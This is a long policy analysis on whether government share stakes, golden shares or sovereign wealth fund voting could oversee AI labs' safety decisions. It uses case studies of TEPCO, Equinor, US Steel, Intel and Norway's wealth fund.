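After the 2011 accident at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, TEPCO could not compensate the victims without public money. In 2012 a government-backed fund bought shares carrying just over half the votes, which let the state decide who ran the company. The state then had a strong financial interest in TEPCO restarting its largest plant, the seven-reactor Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

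The plant's security was poor. On 20 September 2020, someone entered with another person's ID card, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) reported. In January 2021, TEPCO told the NRA that a contractor had damaged equipment for detecting intruders, and in February it disclosed further faults, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator bans fuel loading at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa*. By March 2021 it was clear that intruders could have entered undetected at 15 places since March 2020, because the backup systems were also defective. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRA provisionally gave the breaches its worst rating, for the first time.

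On 14 April 2021, the NRA prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant or loading it into the reactors, which made a restart impossible. Flin's *TEPCO banned from restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant over safety flaws* (2021) reports that this was the first such order against a commercial nuclear site in Japan. The Mainichi's *TEPCO Banned from Restarting Nuclear Plant over Safety Flaws* (2021) called it a blow to the company's efforts to turn its business around. The NRA lifted the ban on 27 December 2023.

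The ban could have been very expensive for the state. Each of the two newest reactors can produce 1,356 megawatts, according to World Nuclear News' *NRA lifts ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fuel activities*. At the earlier example's profit of $30 per megawatt-hour, one reactor would make about $1 million a day, or close to $1 billion over the 32 months of the ban. TEPCO also needed local consent to restart, so the ban did not cause all of that loss. But the NRA imposed it when it could not have known how long consent would take.

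Japan had created the NRA in 2012 to replace a regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so the order is some evidence that this kind of separation works. Public fear probably helped too, because ten years after Fukushima, an official who overlooked broken security equipment at a TEPCO plant would have taken a serious political risk. An AI regulator might not have similar public support until after a disaster.

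It isn't publicly known when the state's representatives learned about the detectors. Either way, majority state control did not prevent a year of defective security at a company under national scrutiny. Once TEPCO had reported the damage, the NRA could send inspectors to examine the equipment, and nobody could seriously dispute what they found. Evidence that an AI model is dangerous will usually be easier to dispute.

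### Equinor's near miss at Gullfaks C

Norway owns about two-thirds of Equinor, which was called Statoil until 2018. The government votes at shareholder meetings but keeps ministers and civil servants off the board. In 2010 the petroleum ministry held the shares, while the safety regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), answered to the labour ministry.

On 19 May 2010, a month after BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, gas pressure suddenly rose in a well that Statoil (now Equinor) was drilling from its Gullfaks C platform in the North Sea. Statoil evacuated 89 workers, according to Drilling Contractor. Equinor's *Gullfaks incident entails drill routine changes* (2010) reports that the company then spent two months restoring one of the well's two safety barriers. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority concluded that "only chance averted a sub-surface blowout and/or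 explosion," in a statement that Bud's Offshore Energy (2010) reproduced.

Workers and their unions had been complaining about safety on the platform for months, NewsinEnglish.no reported. The PSA found serious faults in how Statoil had planned the well, managed its risks and checked its own work. Statoil's internal investigation had already reached largely the same conclusions, according to the Oil & Gas Journal (2010). The environmental group Bellona (2010) accused the company of understating the danger and asked the police to investigate, which they did. Statoil later conceded that it could have been clearer with the regulator, according to Chesshyre's *Statoil admits 'dialogue' doubts over Gullfaks C near miss*.

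Production stopped for almost two months, at an estimated cost of 1,084 million kroner, according to Norsk Oljemuseum's *Code red*. Much of the oil could still be sold later, which reduced the loss. Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and owns two-thirds of Statoil, so the state takes about 93% of each extra krone the company earns. The US government would take 60.5% of each extra dollar earned by a lab it half owned. The PSA was therefore criticising a company in which its government had a far greater financial interest than any American proposal would create.

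The PSA ordered Statoil to review its work on Gullfaks wells and to commission an independent study of why it hadn't learned from earlier incidents, including a 2004 blowout on its Snorre A platform. The study found that leaders needed to listen more to employees and get better at accepting criticism, according to NewsinEnglish.no's *Statoil learns from Gullfaks trouble* (2011). According to Meland's *Code red*, the study also identified Statoil's 2007 merger with Norsk Hydro's oil business as a cause. The state was the largest shareholder in both companies and had supported the merger, so a commercial decision it made as an owner may have contributed to the near miss.

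Navingo's *PSA Norway Outlines Extensive Order for Statoil* reported that the regulator later declared the order fulfilled. In 2016, Statoil lost control of another well, on the Troll field. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway found that the breaches "largely coincide" with those of 2004 and 2010. Parts of the company had repeated the problem even though an independent regulator had diagnosed it correctly and pressed the company about it for years.

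### When separating owner and regulator works

Norway divides its oil administration among a state company that produces oil, a ministry that sets policy and a regulator that provides oversight and technical expertise. Development agencies have considered recommending this arrangement to other countries. The OECD's guidelines for state-owned companies call on states to clearly separate their role as owner from their other roles, especially market regulation. The guidelines' main purpose is fair competition between state-owned and private companies, but the same separation might also protect safety.

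Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011), in *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'*, studied ten oil-producing countries and concluded that the arrangement is not necessary for success. Separation worked in countries with both capable institutions and strong political competition. Leaders without serious rivals could often manage the industry well through a single body, though a change of government might undo this. Countries short of skilled officials sometimes did better by combining the roles until the shortage eased.

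Countries with lively political competition but weak institutions had the most trouble. No one could control the whole industry, and separation was also hard to carry out. *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, an earlier version of the work, gives Nigeria as an example and recommends small, lasting improvements in technical skill.

The United States has strong political competition and generally capable institutions, which should favour separating the regulator from the owner. Separation keeps the owner from interfering with the regulator's judgement, but the regulator also needs expertise, and capacity varies between agencies. NHTSA was legally separate from the Treasury, but it still had people without airbag training analysing airbag failures. A new AI regulator would have the same problem if it couldn't hire people who understood the models, and labs pay far more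 than governments do.

Thurber and his co-authors measured how well countries developed their oil industries, not how safely. A single powerful body might be good at producing oil but reluctant to admit leaks. Their finding that separation is unnecessary therefore doesn't show that one agency could safely both own and regulate AI labs. *Norway's Evolving Champion*, a history of Statoil, adds that Norway's success depended on much more than its formula for dividing roles. For example, Statoil's critics included well-organised unions and environmental groups, which another country wouldn't gain by copying that formula.

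### Who found the danger, and who could act on it

| Company | State's share at the time | Who exposed the failure | Regulator's relation to the owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volkswagen | 20% of the votes | University researchers and US authorities | Foreign, with no stake |
| General Motors | From 60.8% down to zero | A victim's family, then GM itself | Same government, different department |
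| TEPCO | Just over half the votes | TEPCO's own reports and the NRA's inspections | Same government, separate agency |
| Equinor | About two-thirds | The incident itself, then Statoil and the PSA | Same government, different ministry |

No state-appointed director exposed any of these failures, and the size of the state's stake made no obvious difference. Engineers, platform workers and, at GM, company lawyers knew about the problems first. Such employees rarely report to the board, and a government appointee who met only the chief executive would have learned little of what they knew.

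The four regulators differed more in what they could find out than in their formal independence. NHTSA and the NRA were each part of the government that owned the shares, but the NRA could send inspectors to look at a broken detector. NHTSA had the legal power to inspect carmakers' records but, according to the audit, had never used it. Its head of defect investigations told the auditors that it relied on an "honor system".

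At an AI lab, the most useful right would therefore be to have people who can understand the test data and the staff who run the tests get direct access to both. If the government appointed directors, it would do better to choose people who could question a safety team than former officials picked for their political experience. Directors would also need permission to speak to employees without going through management.

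### The limits of four chosen cases

These four companies were chosen because they failed, so they can't show whether state ownership makes failure more or less likely. Private companies have had comparable failures. BP, for example, had one in the same spring as Statoil's near miss. To compare failure rates, one would need to know how many companies of each kind took similar risks without an accident.

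Prosecutors investigated whether GM had broken the law, and the auditors examined NHTSA's procedures. Neither set out to determine whether the Treasury's shares influenced anyone, so their silence about it is weaker evidence than an explicit finding of no influence would be. The auditors also worked for the Department of Transportation, part of the same executive branch as the Treasury, although by then the government had sold its shares and had less to protect.

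The dangers at all four companies were familiar. Regulators already knew that diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, that airbags need power, and that gas escapes from badly planned wells. With a new AI model, a lab and its regulator may have to discover the danger before either can conceal it or act on it.

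## The record of golden shares and recent US government stakes

At Volkswagen, General Motors, TEPCO and Equinor, the state held large blocks of shares but had no specific right to stop a dangerous product. A golden share could give the state that right. The US government got its first golden share in June 2025, in US Steel, and relied on it within three months to keep a plant running.

### US Steel and the Granite City plant

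The Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel in December 2023. President Biden blocked the purchase on national security grounds, but President Trump allowed it after the companies signed a security agreement. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, list the powers that came with the government's single share. The government can appoint and remove one independent director, and it can block:

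- cuts to the roughly $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest
- a change of name or headquarters
- a move of the company's legal home abroad
- transfers of production or jobs abroad
- major purchases of competing American businesses
- certain decisions on closing or idling plants, trade, labour and foreign sourcing

The share pays no dividends and carries no other votes. PublicSource reported that its powers belong to Trump personally while he is president and pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other president. In his *Letter of November 20, 2025*, Trump delegated the vetoes to a senior Commerce official and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce lawyer, as the government's director.

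The first test came in September 2025, when US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The company's new charter barred it from closing or idling the plant before June 2027, apart from temporary stoppages, according to S&P Global (2025). But US Steel planned to keep paying the roughly 800 workers, so it could argue that it was neither closing nor idling the plant. Hart's theory of ownership is about cases like this one, which the written terms don't clearly settle.

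US Steel reversed its decision to stop processing at a plant after the commerce secretary told the company that Trump would use the golden share. The White House said it had succeeded "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority," according to Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025). US Steel wouldn't discuss what had happened. Because the threat was enough, the public had no formal decision or written reasons to examine.

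The government officially holds the share for national security, but at Granite City it used the share to protect jobs. None of the listed vetoes concerns accidents. In August 2025, less than two months after the government got the share, an explosion at US Steel's coke plant in Clairton, Pennsylvania, killed two workers. The share gave the government no say over how the company maintained the plant.

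The golden share only partly protects jobs, because it doesn't stop US Steel from moving work to non-union plants within the United States. That was one of the steelworkers' union's main fears, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). A labour law professor quoted there thought the veto would help the union under a consistently pro-union president but was otherwise "a wild card". A safety veto would be similarly unpredictable under a president with no settled view on AI safety.

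*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an analysis in the Harvard Law Review, defends the golden share as more flexible than the fixed conditions the government usually imposes on foreign buyers. The company can try to persuade the government not to use its veto in a particular case. That would be an advantage in AI too, where fixed conditions soon become outdated. But the security agreement is confidential, so outsiders can't tell what the company offers in return for permission.

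### Intel's silent shareholder

The US government's stake in Intel, the chipmaker, is almost the reverse of a golden share, because it is a large investment that carries very little control. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company agreed in August 2025 to issue up to 433.3 million shares in return for $8.87 billion. Intel had already won this money, with $5.7 billion coming from grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the government. The government paid an average of $20.47 a share, below the market price, and received 9.9% of the company but no board seat, according to Evertiq's *US government takes 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025).

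The Commerce Department must vote for the nominees and recommendations of Intel's board and against any others. It may vote freely only where Intel might break the deal, become unable to carry it out, or seriously damage its relationship with the government. LPE Project, a left-leaning law and economics forum, objected that the contract prohibits the government from steering a company it has invested in.

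A 5% government stake in an AI lab on the same terms could slightly weaken safety. If outside shareholders proposed stricter testing and the board opposed it, the government would have to vote its 5% against the proposal.

Intel's deal contains one substitute for a veto. The government received warrants for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip-manufacturing business. At the early November 2026 share price of about $55, those warrants would be worth roughly $8.5 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. Intel can still sell the factories, but it has a strong financial reason not to. A government could design similar warrants that take effect if an AI lab abandons a safety commitment, though a court would need a clear test of whether the lab had done so.

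Intel warned its investors about several consequences of the stake:

- Foreign governments might impose new restrictions on the company, which made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States.
- Other agencies might also want shares in exchange for grants.
- The government's holding, together with its power over laws and regulations, might discourage potential partners and limit future deals.
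- Congress, a court or a later administration might decide that the transaction was unauthorised.

Companies list many unlikely dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence that any of this will happen.

The most important term of the Intel deal for AI may be the government's agreement to treat most of the company's obligations under the original grant as discharged. Lawfare judged this contrary to the spirit of the CHIPS Act, because the public got shares instead of a guarantee of new factories. A government could make the same mistake with an AI lab by accepting stock in return for dropping a testing requirement, and both sides could call the result a good deal for taxpayers.

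Court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit show how the government obtained Intel's consent. According to company notes described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), Shapiro, whom Trump later put on US Steel's board, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said refusal would have consequences he couldn't predict. Earlier that month, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, yet the directors approved the deal two days later.

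Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A hearing on their motion to dismiss the case is due on 10 December 2026. Whatever the court decides, officials were evidently willing to use the government's other powers to get shares, so the label "voluntary" is weak evidence that a company gave a stake freely.

Since then, the government has mostly held the stock. Intel again registered the shares for possible resale in January 2026, and the one-year ban on selling them ended in August. Based on the number of shares that Intel (2026) reported in March, the stake had shrunk to about 8.6% of the company. It was worth about $61 billion in June and $24 billion in early November, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). That $37 billion fall in less than five months is almost as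 large as the value of OpenAI's proposed 5% stake. Officials who hold shares in a lab would have to accept such swings without blaming the regulator.

### Other deals and their legal basis

By February 2026 the US government had direct stakes in 12 private companies and was the largest shareholder in most of them (Lincicome 2026, *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump’s State Corporatism*). Many of these companies supply minerals or weapons. The table shows four Defense Department investments, with figures from *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes* (Press 2026).

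| Company | Government's holding | What the company supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MP Materials | 15%, valued at $400 million | Rare earths for magnets |
| Trilogy Metals | 10% | Minerals |
| A joint venture with Korea Zinc | 40% | Smelted metals |
| L3Harris's missile business | $1 billion of preferred stock that can convert into ordinary shares | Solid rocket motors |

The government made these deals to secure supply. They also make it both shareholder and customer, most clearly at L3Harris, where the Pentagon openly linked its investment to long-term purchases. Press thinks this may give competitors a way to sue, since federal law requires fair competition for contracts. If the government owned part of OpenAI and chose it over Anthropic for a military contract, Anthropic could make the same complaint.

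No statute expressly authorised any of the main deals. Officials relied on broad wording in laws that gave them other powers over the companies. For US Steel, they used the Defense Production Act, which lets a federal committee review foreign takeovers and attach conditions to protect national security. Courts can't question the president's finding that a takeover is a threat. For Intel, they used the CHIPS Act, which neither permits nor forbids taking shares. Senators Sanders and Warren had proposed an amendment requiring the government to take shares or warrants from companies that received grants, but the Senate never adopted it.

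The Pentagon has the weakest legal case for buying shares. Press argues that the part of the Defense Production Act it might rely on would require the president to certify a shortage and, for spending above $50 million, Congress to give prior approval. Press found no sign of either. The administration had earlier asked Congress for authority to buy shares and didn't get it. A December 2025 amendment to the law on the department's industrial fund lists the permitted uses of the money, which don't include buying shares.

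An AI lab gives the government fewer such openings. It is not selling itself to a foreign company, and it has no factory grant for the government to convert into stock. A large foreign investment might trigger a security review, depending on what rights the investor received. Officials could also demand shares in exchange for a licence or contract, though Lawfare predicts that doing this regularly would eventually lead to a lawsuit.

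Three other legal obstacles make an act of Congress the safer route:

- The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 bars agencies from acquiring a corporation to act as an agency without specific authority. This matters more for a controlling stake than for 5%.
- The Supreme Court sometimes requires Congress to speak clearly before the executive makes decisions of great economic importance, and taking half of the AI industry would surely qualify.
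- Only Congress can appropriate money, so a president who accepted donated shares would still need its approval to pay the returns to citizens.

A deal without clear legal authority might survive for years because a company that agreed to it is unlikely to sue. A shareholder, not Intel, brought the Intel case. But legal doubt would be especially harmful to a safety veto, because a lab would have most reason to challenge the veto when the government used it. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would give one Pentagon office explicit authority to buy shares, and would limit the amounts and the industries. That would settle some of the doubt about stakes in arms and minerals companies, but it might not cover AI labs.

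### One per cent of a Chinese internet company

A tiny shareholding can give a government considerable influence over a company, as it has in China. In 2021 a fund linked to China's internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. The government's director has a say over business strategy and over content on ByteDance's Chinese platforms, such as the video app Douyin. ByteDance said the arrangement was necessary for a news licence in China and did not affect TikTok, its international app. In 2023 the government acquired similar shares in the Alibaba and Tencent groups.

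These shares are mainly a tool for political control. The New York Sun's *The Problem With Trump's 'Golden Share' in U.S. Steel* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that they let officials influence companies without "a public battle". This also makes their effect hard to measure, because an article a platform quietly never publishes leaves no trace.

Golden shares may add less to the Chinese government's control than they seem to. Chinese platforms already need government licences and must obey censorship rules, and officials can punish those that don't. The legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in 2015 that large Chinese companies depend on the state in similar ways whether or not it owns them. A government-appointed director probably makes control faster and more detailed, since officials can comment on a decision before it takes effect. A safety regulator would want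 the same early access to an AI lab, but a political instruction to a model can differ from a safety instruction by only a few lines of training guidance that no customer sees.

### Europe's golden shares and Deutsche Telekom

European governments used golden shares widely when they privatised companies in the 1970s and 1980s, but had given up most of them by 2000, according to the Financial Times' *Golden shares*. Those that remain include Britain's in the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and France's in Thales. They mostly serve to keep strategic companies in national hands.

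The EU's top court ruled against many golden shares because they could deter investors from other member states. On one day in 2002, it rejected France's special rights over the oil company Elf Aquitaine but accepted Belgium's rights over two gas companies. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, explains that the Belgian government could oppose only specific decisions, had to give reasons and was subject to judicial review. The court was protecting investors, but the same conditions would also limit political abuse.

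Ordinary shares can give a government similar power if other owners are divided or the law favours it. Lower Saxony has a veto at Volkswagen. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in Renault from 15% to almost 20%. It used those votes to defeat a board proposal to keep one vote per share, and so gained double votes for its long-held shares. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites this episode to argue against OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake. The episode is a fair warning about stakes with votes, but R Street treats partial stakes and golden shares as the same thing. An Intel-style stake would not have given France that power.

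R Street Institute also cites Airbus, where the French president and the German chancellor negotiated how to divide job cuts between their countries' plants after the A380 airliner had production trouble in 2006. Its remaining example is Deutsche Telekom, in which Germany kept a large stake after selling the first shares in 1996. R Street argues that state backing led the company to protect its old copper network and lobby for favourable rules, and that Germany fell behind Scandinavia in broadband as a result. It gives no figures to separate the effect of ownership from other causes. The comparison with Scandinavia also complicates its argument, because the Swedish and Norwegian states owned large parts of Telia and Telenor, their countries' leading telephone companies.

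The charge that Germany protected its own company has better evidence. In 2007 Germany passed a law that largely shielded Telekom's new high-speed network from regulation, and the EU's court ruled against the law in 2009. The government said it wanted to encourage investment, which may have been true, but it also owned about a third of Telekom. For AI safety, exempting the state's own lab from regulation would be more worrying than a delay like the one in broadband, since some delay in AI development might be welcome.

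### A golden share for safety

No government in these cases used its special rights to make a product safer. But no one designed the rights for that purpose, so the record doesn't show that such a right would fail. A golden share also suits AI safety in one respect, because a veto keeps things as they are, and before release that means a dangerous model stays unreleased.

To be useful, the veto would have to cover more than public releases.

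| Decision that needs consent | What the holder would have to know |
| --- | --- |
| Releasing a model above an agreed level of danger | All test results, including failed tests, with time to repeat them |
| Using such a model inside the company | Where the lab uses it, especially in AI research |
| Starting or greatly extending a very large training run | Planned computing power and forecasts of the model's abilities |
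| Weakening the lab's safety policy | The proposed change and the safety team's objections |
| Transferring a powerful model or its developers to another company | Contracts, buyers' security and planned reorganisations |

The last veto would prevent a lab from avoiding the other vetoes by moving its work to a subsidiary or partner. The holder would also need the power to order a model's withdrawal, because a veto over new decisions cannot address a danger that emerges after release.

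The holder of the golden share would have to decide whether a model was above the agreed level, because a lab that decided for itself could avoid the veto by testing less rigorously. The holder would therefore need technical staff with access to the model and to the people who test it. US Steel's arrangement is a partial template. Three independent directors supervise the company's security agreement and report to both the board and the government. At a lab, at least some of these directors would need to be able to understand an experiment.

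The Belgian conditions would need some adjustment. Written reasons and a deadline would make it harder for officials to hold up a model indefinitely. But if courts required proof of danger, the government could no longer act on suspicion. A judge could instead check that officials had a genuine safety reason and had considered the evidence, without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

The most obvious abuse would be for an official to delay a harmless model until the lab made an unrelated concession, such as changing its chatbot's political answers or agreeing to a military contract. Anthropic's February 2026 dispute with the government over surveillance and autonomous weapons could have gone differently if the government had held a veto over the company's next release. The official might never have to use the veto formally, as at Granite City.

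A government could also abuse its golden share by approving too much. If officials wanted a lab to beat its Chinese rivals, they could approve a risky model, and the lab could then cite that approval in its defence. Officials would also approve some models because they feared blame for refusing. In *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, Noah (2026) thought the US Steel share had put Trump in a political bind. An official with a veto over AI would be in one too, because voters could blame that official for a disaster after approval or for lost jobs after refusal.

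Several safeguards would help. A body whose members the president can't easily dismiss, like the proposed Sanders commission, could hold the share and publish every condition it requested, including informal ones. US Steel's charter bars people linked to Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace the company's managers, from using the president's powers. A lab's charter could similarly exclude anyone with a financial interest in a rival.

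A veto at one lab would also leave its competitors free to release similar models, so the government would need a share in each lab or a law that covered them all. Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* suggests asking, before any government investment, whether another tool would work better. A licensing law could give an agency every power in the table. A golden share requires the lab's agreement, but a lab can agree to it quickly and write it into its charter. Managers who ignored it would then be breaking the company's own rules.

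### What Anthropic and OpenAI already have

Two labs have already given special rights to bodies that are supposed to put safety or the public interest first. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could, over time, use its majority of board seats to install directors who would dismiss a reckless chief executive. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it also promised the trustees notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. This notice is useful but doesn't give the trustees a veto, so if they objected to a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, perhaps after the model was already in use.

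The trust has broader power than a golden share but less immediate power over a particular model. It has no financial interest in a release, though founders and employees may be able to overrule it. A government share could be harder to remove, but only if its terms required the government's consent to any change.

OpenAI's foundation comes much closer to the safety share described above. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, the foundation's safety committee can require precautions, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns.

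However, the foundation owned about 26% of the company at the time, so a long delay could reduce the value of its endowment. Most of its directors, though not the safety committee's chair, also sat on the company's board, which makes it harder for them to judge the company's plans independently.

A government golden share at OpenAI would therefore largely duplicate an existing power and give it to someone with less financial interest and more political interest. At Anthropic, it would add a direct veto that the trust doesn't appear to have. At either lab, independent testers and a duty to publish decisions could strengthen the existing body first, without anyone having to decide whether a president should hold the veto.

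## How sovereign wealth funds have acted as shareholders

A sovereign wealth fund usually has a great deal of money in companies it can't control, whereas a golden share gives a government a veto but almost no financial stake. The largest one, Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, is worth about $2.3 trillion and owns shares in roughly 7,200 companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Its record gives some idea of how a US fund with small stakes in AI labs might behave.

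### How a fund can influence a company

Stewardship is investors' term for using votes, meetings and share sales to influence companies. The most visible part is voting, through which shareholders elect directors, approve executives' pay and decide on proposals from other shareholders. In the United States and Canada, most of these proposals are advisory, so a board can ignore one that wins a majority. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the part of Norway's central bank that runs the country's sovereign wealth fund, voted on 108,325 proposals in 2025, according to its report *Responsible investment 2025*. When it can, NBIM announces its votes five days before each meeting, which lets other investors follow its lead.

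Funds also talk to companies in private. NBIM held 3,198 company meetings in 2025 and publishes how many covered each subject. The use of capital came up in 863 of them, climate change in 422 and data privacy in 16. NBIM has no separate category for AI, though it may count some conversations about AI under other headings.

A fund can publish its expectations so that boards know how it will judge them. It can also exclude a company from its portfolio on ethical grounds. Selling the shares takes no money out of the company, because another investor buys them, and the fund loses its vote. If exclusion influences the company at all, it does so through embarrassment or a lower share price.

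NBIM doesn't coordinate its votes with other investors, hire lobbyists or approach foreign governments, though it answers regulators' public consultations. NBIM's *Our voting* (2025) also rules out applying its policies where that would count as seeking to influence control of a US-listed company. NBIM could therefore ask Alphabet for a report on AI safety, but it wouldn't try to replace the board to get one.

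### Why a diversified owner might want safer AI

A universal owner is an investor with shares in so many companies that harm done by one lowers the value of the others. If a lab's model helps criminals shut down banks and hospitals, the lab's other shareholders may lose little, but a universal owner loses money on its shares in the banks.

In the earlier example, the owners of a $1 trillion lab refused a $5 billion precaution that would have lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, because it was worth at most $1 billion to them. Now let a fund own the same share *s* of every listed company, and let *K* be the value that other companies would lose in the catastrophe. The fund wants the precaution when

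*s* × *c* < *s* × Δ*p* × (*W* + *K*).

The *s* cancels out, so the fund's size affects only whether anyone listens to it. The fund favours the precaution if *K* is more than $4 trillion.

By contrast, a fund heavily invested in the lab would lose money on the precaution. If it owned 10% of the lab and 0.1% of everything else, and *K* were $9 trillion, the precaution would cost it $400 million on its lab shares, even after counting the lower risk to the lab, and gain it $9 million elsewhere. A fund that owned only AI labs would gain nothing elsewhere. The proposed Sanders fund would be close to this position because it would hold only AI companies, so its commissioners' concern for safety would have to come from their public mandate.

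The same reasoning can lead a universal owner to oppose delays. If the precaution also delayed a model that would have raised other companies' profits by $50 billion, its total cost to the portfolio would be $55 billion, and *K* would have to exceed $54 trillion. The fund would then oppose the delay more strongly than the lab's own shareholders would. It should most strongly favor precautions that are expensive for the lab but don't keep useful products from customers, such as better security against theft of the model.

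Many harms also don't reduce the value of a portfolio. Mass surveillance may cost shareholders nothing, and replacing workers with AI may raise profits. The fund also has to pay the full cost of any campaign, while other investors get most of the benefit. In 2024 it owned about 1.5% of all listed shares, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024). It would therefore get about $15 million of every $1 billion that safer AI added to the stock market, which would still pay for many analysts.

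NBIM's leaders accept at least part of the universal-owner argument. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho write that a long-term, diversified investor will benefit from comprehensive AI regulation. They expect it to make markets more predictable, settle who is liable for harm and set clear safety standards. They also note that many experts and companies have suggested an international oversight body.

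### What Norway's fund asks of AI companies

The fund first published guidance on AI in August 2023. It holds boards accountable for how their companies develop and use AI, and wants them to have enough expertise to oversee this. It thinks companies should be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and should give auditors or regulators the information they need to check. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho also want independent verification, regular audits and "additional controls" on systems that pose particularly severe risks.

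A frontier lab that followed this guidance would be more open than labs usually are. But the guidance doesn't define a severe risk or specify when a company should hold back a model, so a board could plausibly claim to meet it while releasing nearly any model. The fund's votes are better evidence of what it will insist on.

### How the fund voted on AI

At Amazon's 2025 meeting, NBIM voted with the board against all three AI-related proposals. One asked for an outside review of how the board oversees AI's risks to human rights, and won more than 10% of the vote, according to Manifest's *Amazon Shareholder Proposals*. Another asked how Amazon would meet its climate commitments while building data centres for AI, and won 23.2%, according to ICCR's *Amazon 2025 shareholder proposals*. The third concerned the data used to develop AI.

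Later that year, the fund also opposed a proposal for Microsoft to assess its human rights checks, after reports that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's products for mass surveillance. The fund held about $50 billion of Microsoft's shares at the time, according to Skjeseth (2025), in *Norway*. The proposal received more than 26% of the vote, and Microsoft's shareholders will vote on a similar one on 8 December 2026.

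The fund was more willing to oppose boards in 2026. At Meta, NBIM voted for proposals requesting a data-protection assessment of the company's AI chatbots and a report on its human rights checks, but against proposals for reports on AI training data and on data centres' effect on the climate. At Amazon, NBIM again voted against a report on data centres. Alphabet's shareholders voted in June on six proposals about AI or closely related subjects. The table combines the fund's votes with results from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026).

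| Proposal at Alphabet | Fund's vote | Support | Estimated support without insiders' ten-vote shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report on data used to develop AI | Against | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | For | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on climate goals and AI's energy demand | Against | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Report on customer data privacy | For | 6.0% | 18.5% |
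| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | Against | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | Against | 1.5% | 4.6% |

Across these meetings, the fund supported none of four proposals in 2025 and four of eleven in 2026. None of the fifteen asked a company to test models for catastrophic dangers or to delay a release, so the votes can't show how the fund would respond to such a request. The closest was probably the proposal to add AI risks to the duties of Alphabet's audit committee. NBIM opposed it, seeing no significant gaps in how Alphabet managed these risks. Alphabet's board had pointed to its Risk and Compliance Committee, which it created in October 2025 and which met once that year.

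NBIM's guidance starts with board accountability, so it is odd that the fund voted against proposals on board oversight of AI at both Amazon and Alphabet. Its general explanation is that it supports proposals where a company lags behind its peers or the fund's expectations, and avoids telling boards how to do their job. This policy is reasonable for a shareholder in thousands of companies. But the whole AI industry may be taking too much risk, and a lab that does the same can still compare well with its peers.

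The fund's public backing may make little difference, as the vote on the privacy proposal shows. The proposal concerned whether gaps in Alphabet's policies could let governments use its cloud and AI services for surveillance or targeting. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a coalition of more than 40 investors supported the proposal and that one of the coalition's leaders called NBIM's support a significant boost. It still won less than a fifth of the estimated outside vote. The fund opposed the most popular proposal in the table.

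No outside investor could have changed the result, because Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52.7% of its votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes, while Norway's fund has 1.2% of the shares but 0.5% of the votes, according to The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann's reappointment* (2026). The fund supports giving every share one vote at both companies. About 96% of Alphabet's outside votes also supported this, by the estimate in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, but the proposal failed with 31%. The founders could just as easily outvote a US fund that bought ordinary shares in these companies.

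Many other investors also want more oversight of AI. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) counted 18 AI-related proposals in the 2025 season, of which eight won more than 20% of independent shareholders' votes and five won more than 30%. In 2026, a proposal at Meta won about 27% support, while one on AI bias at IBM won 2.4%, according to Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026).

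The strongest result came at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces. ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (2026) reported that the fund backed every shareholder proposal there in 2026. A proposal for a human rights assessment won 56% of the votes that insiders didn't hold, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement by campaigners for the similar proposal at Microsoft. It is hard to tell whether the fund influenced other investors or simply agreed with them.

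### Does the pressure change companies?

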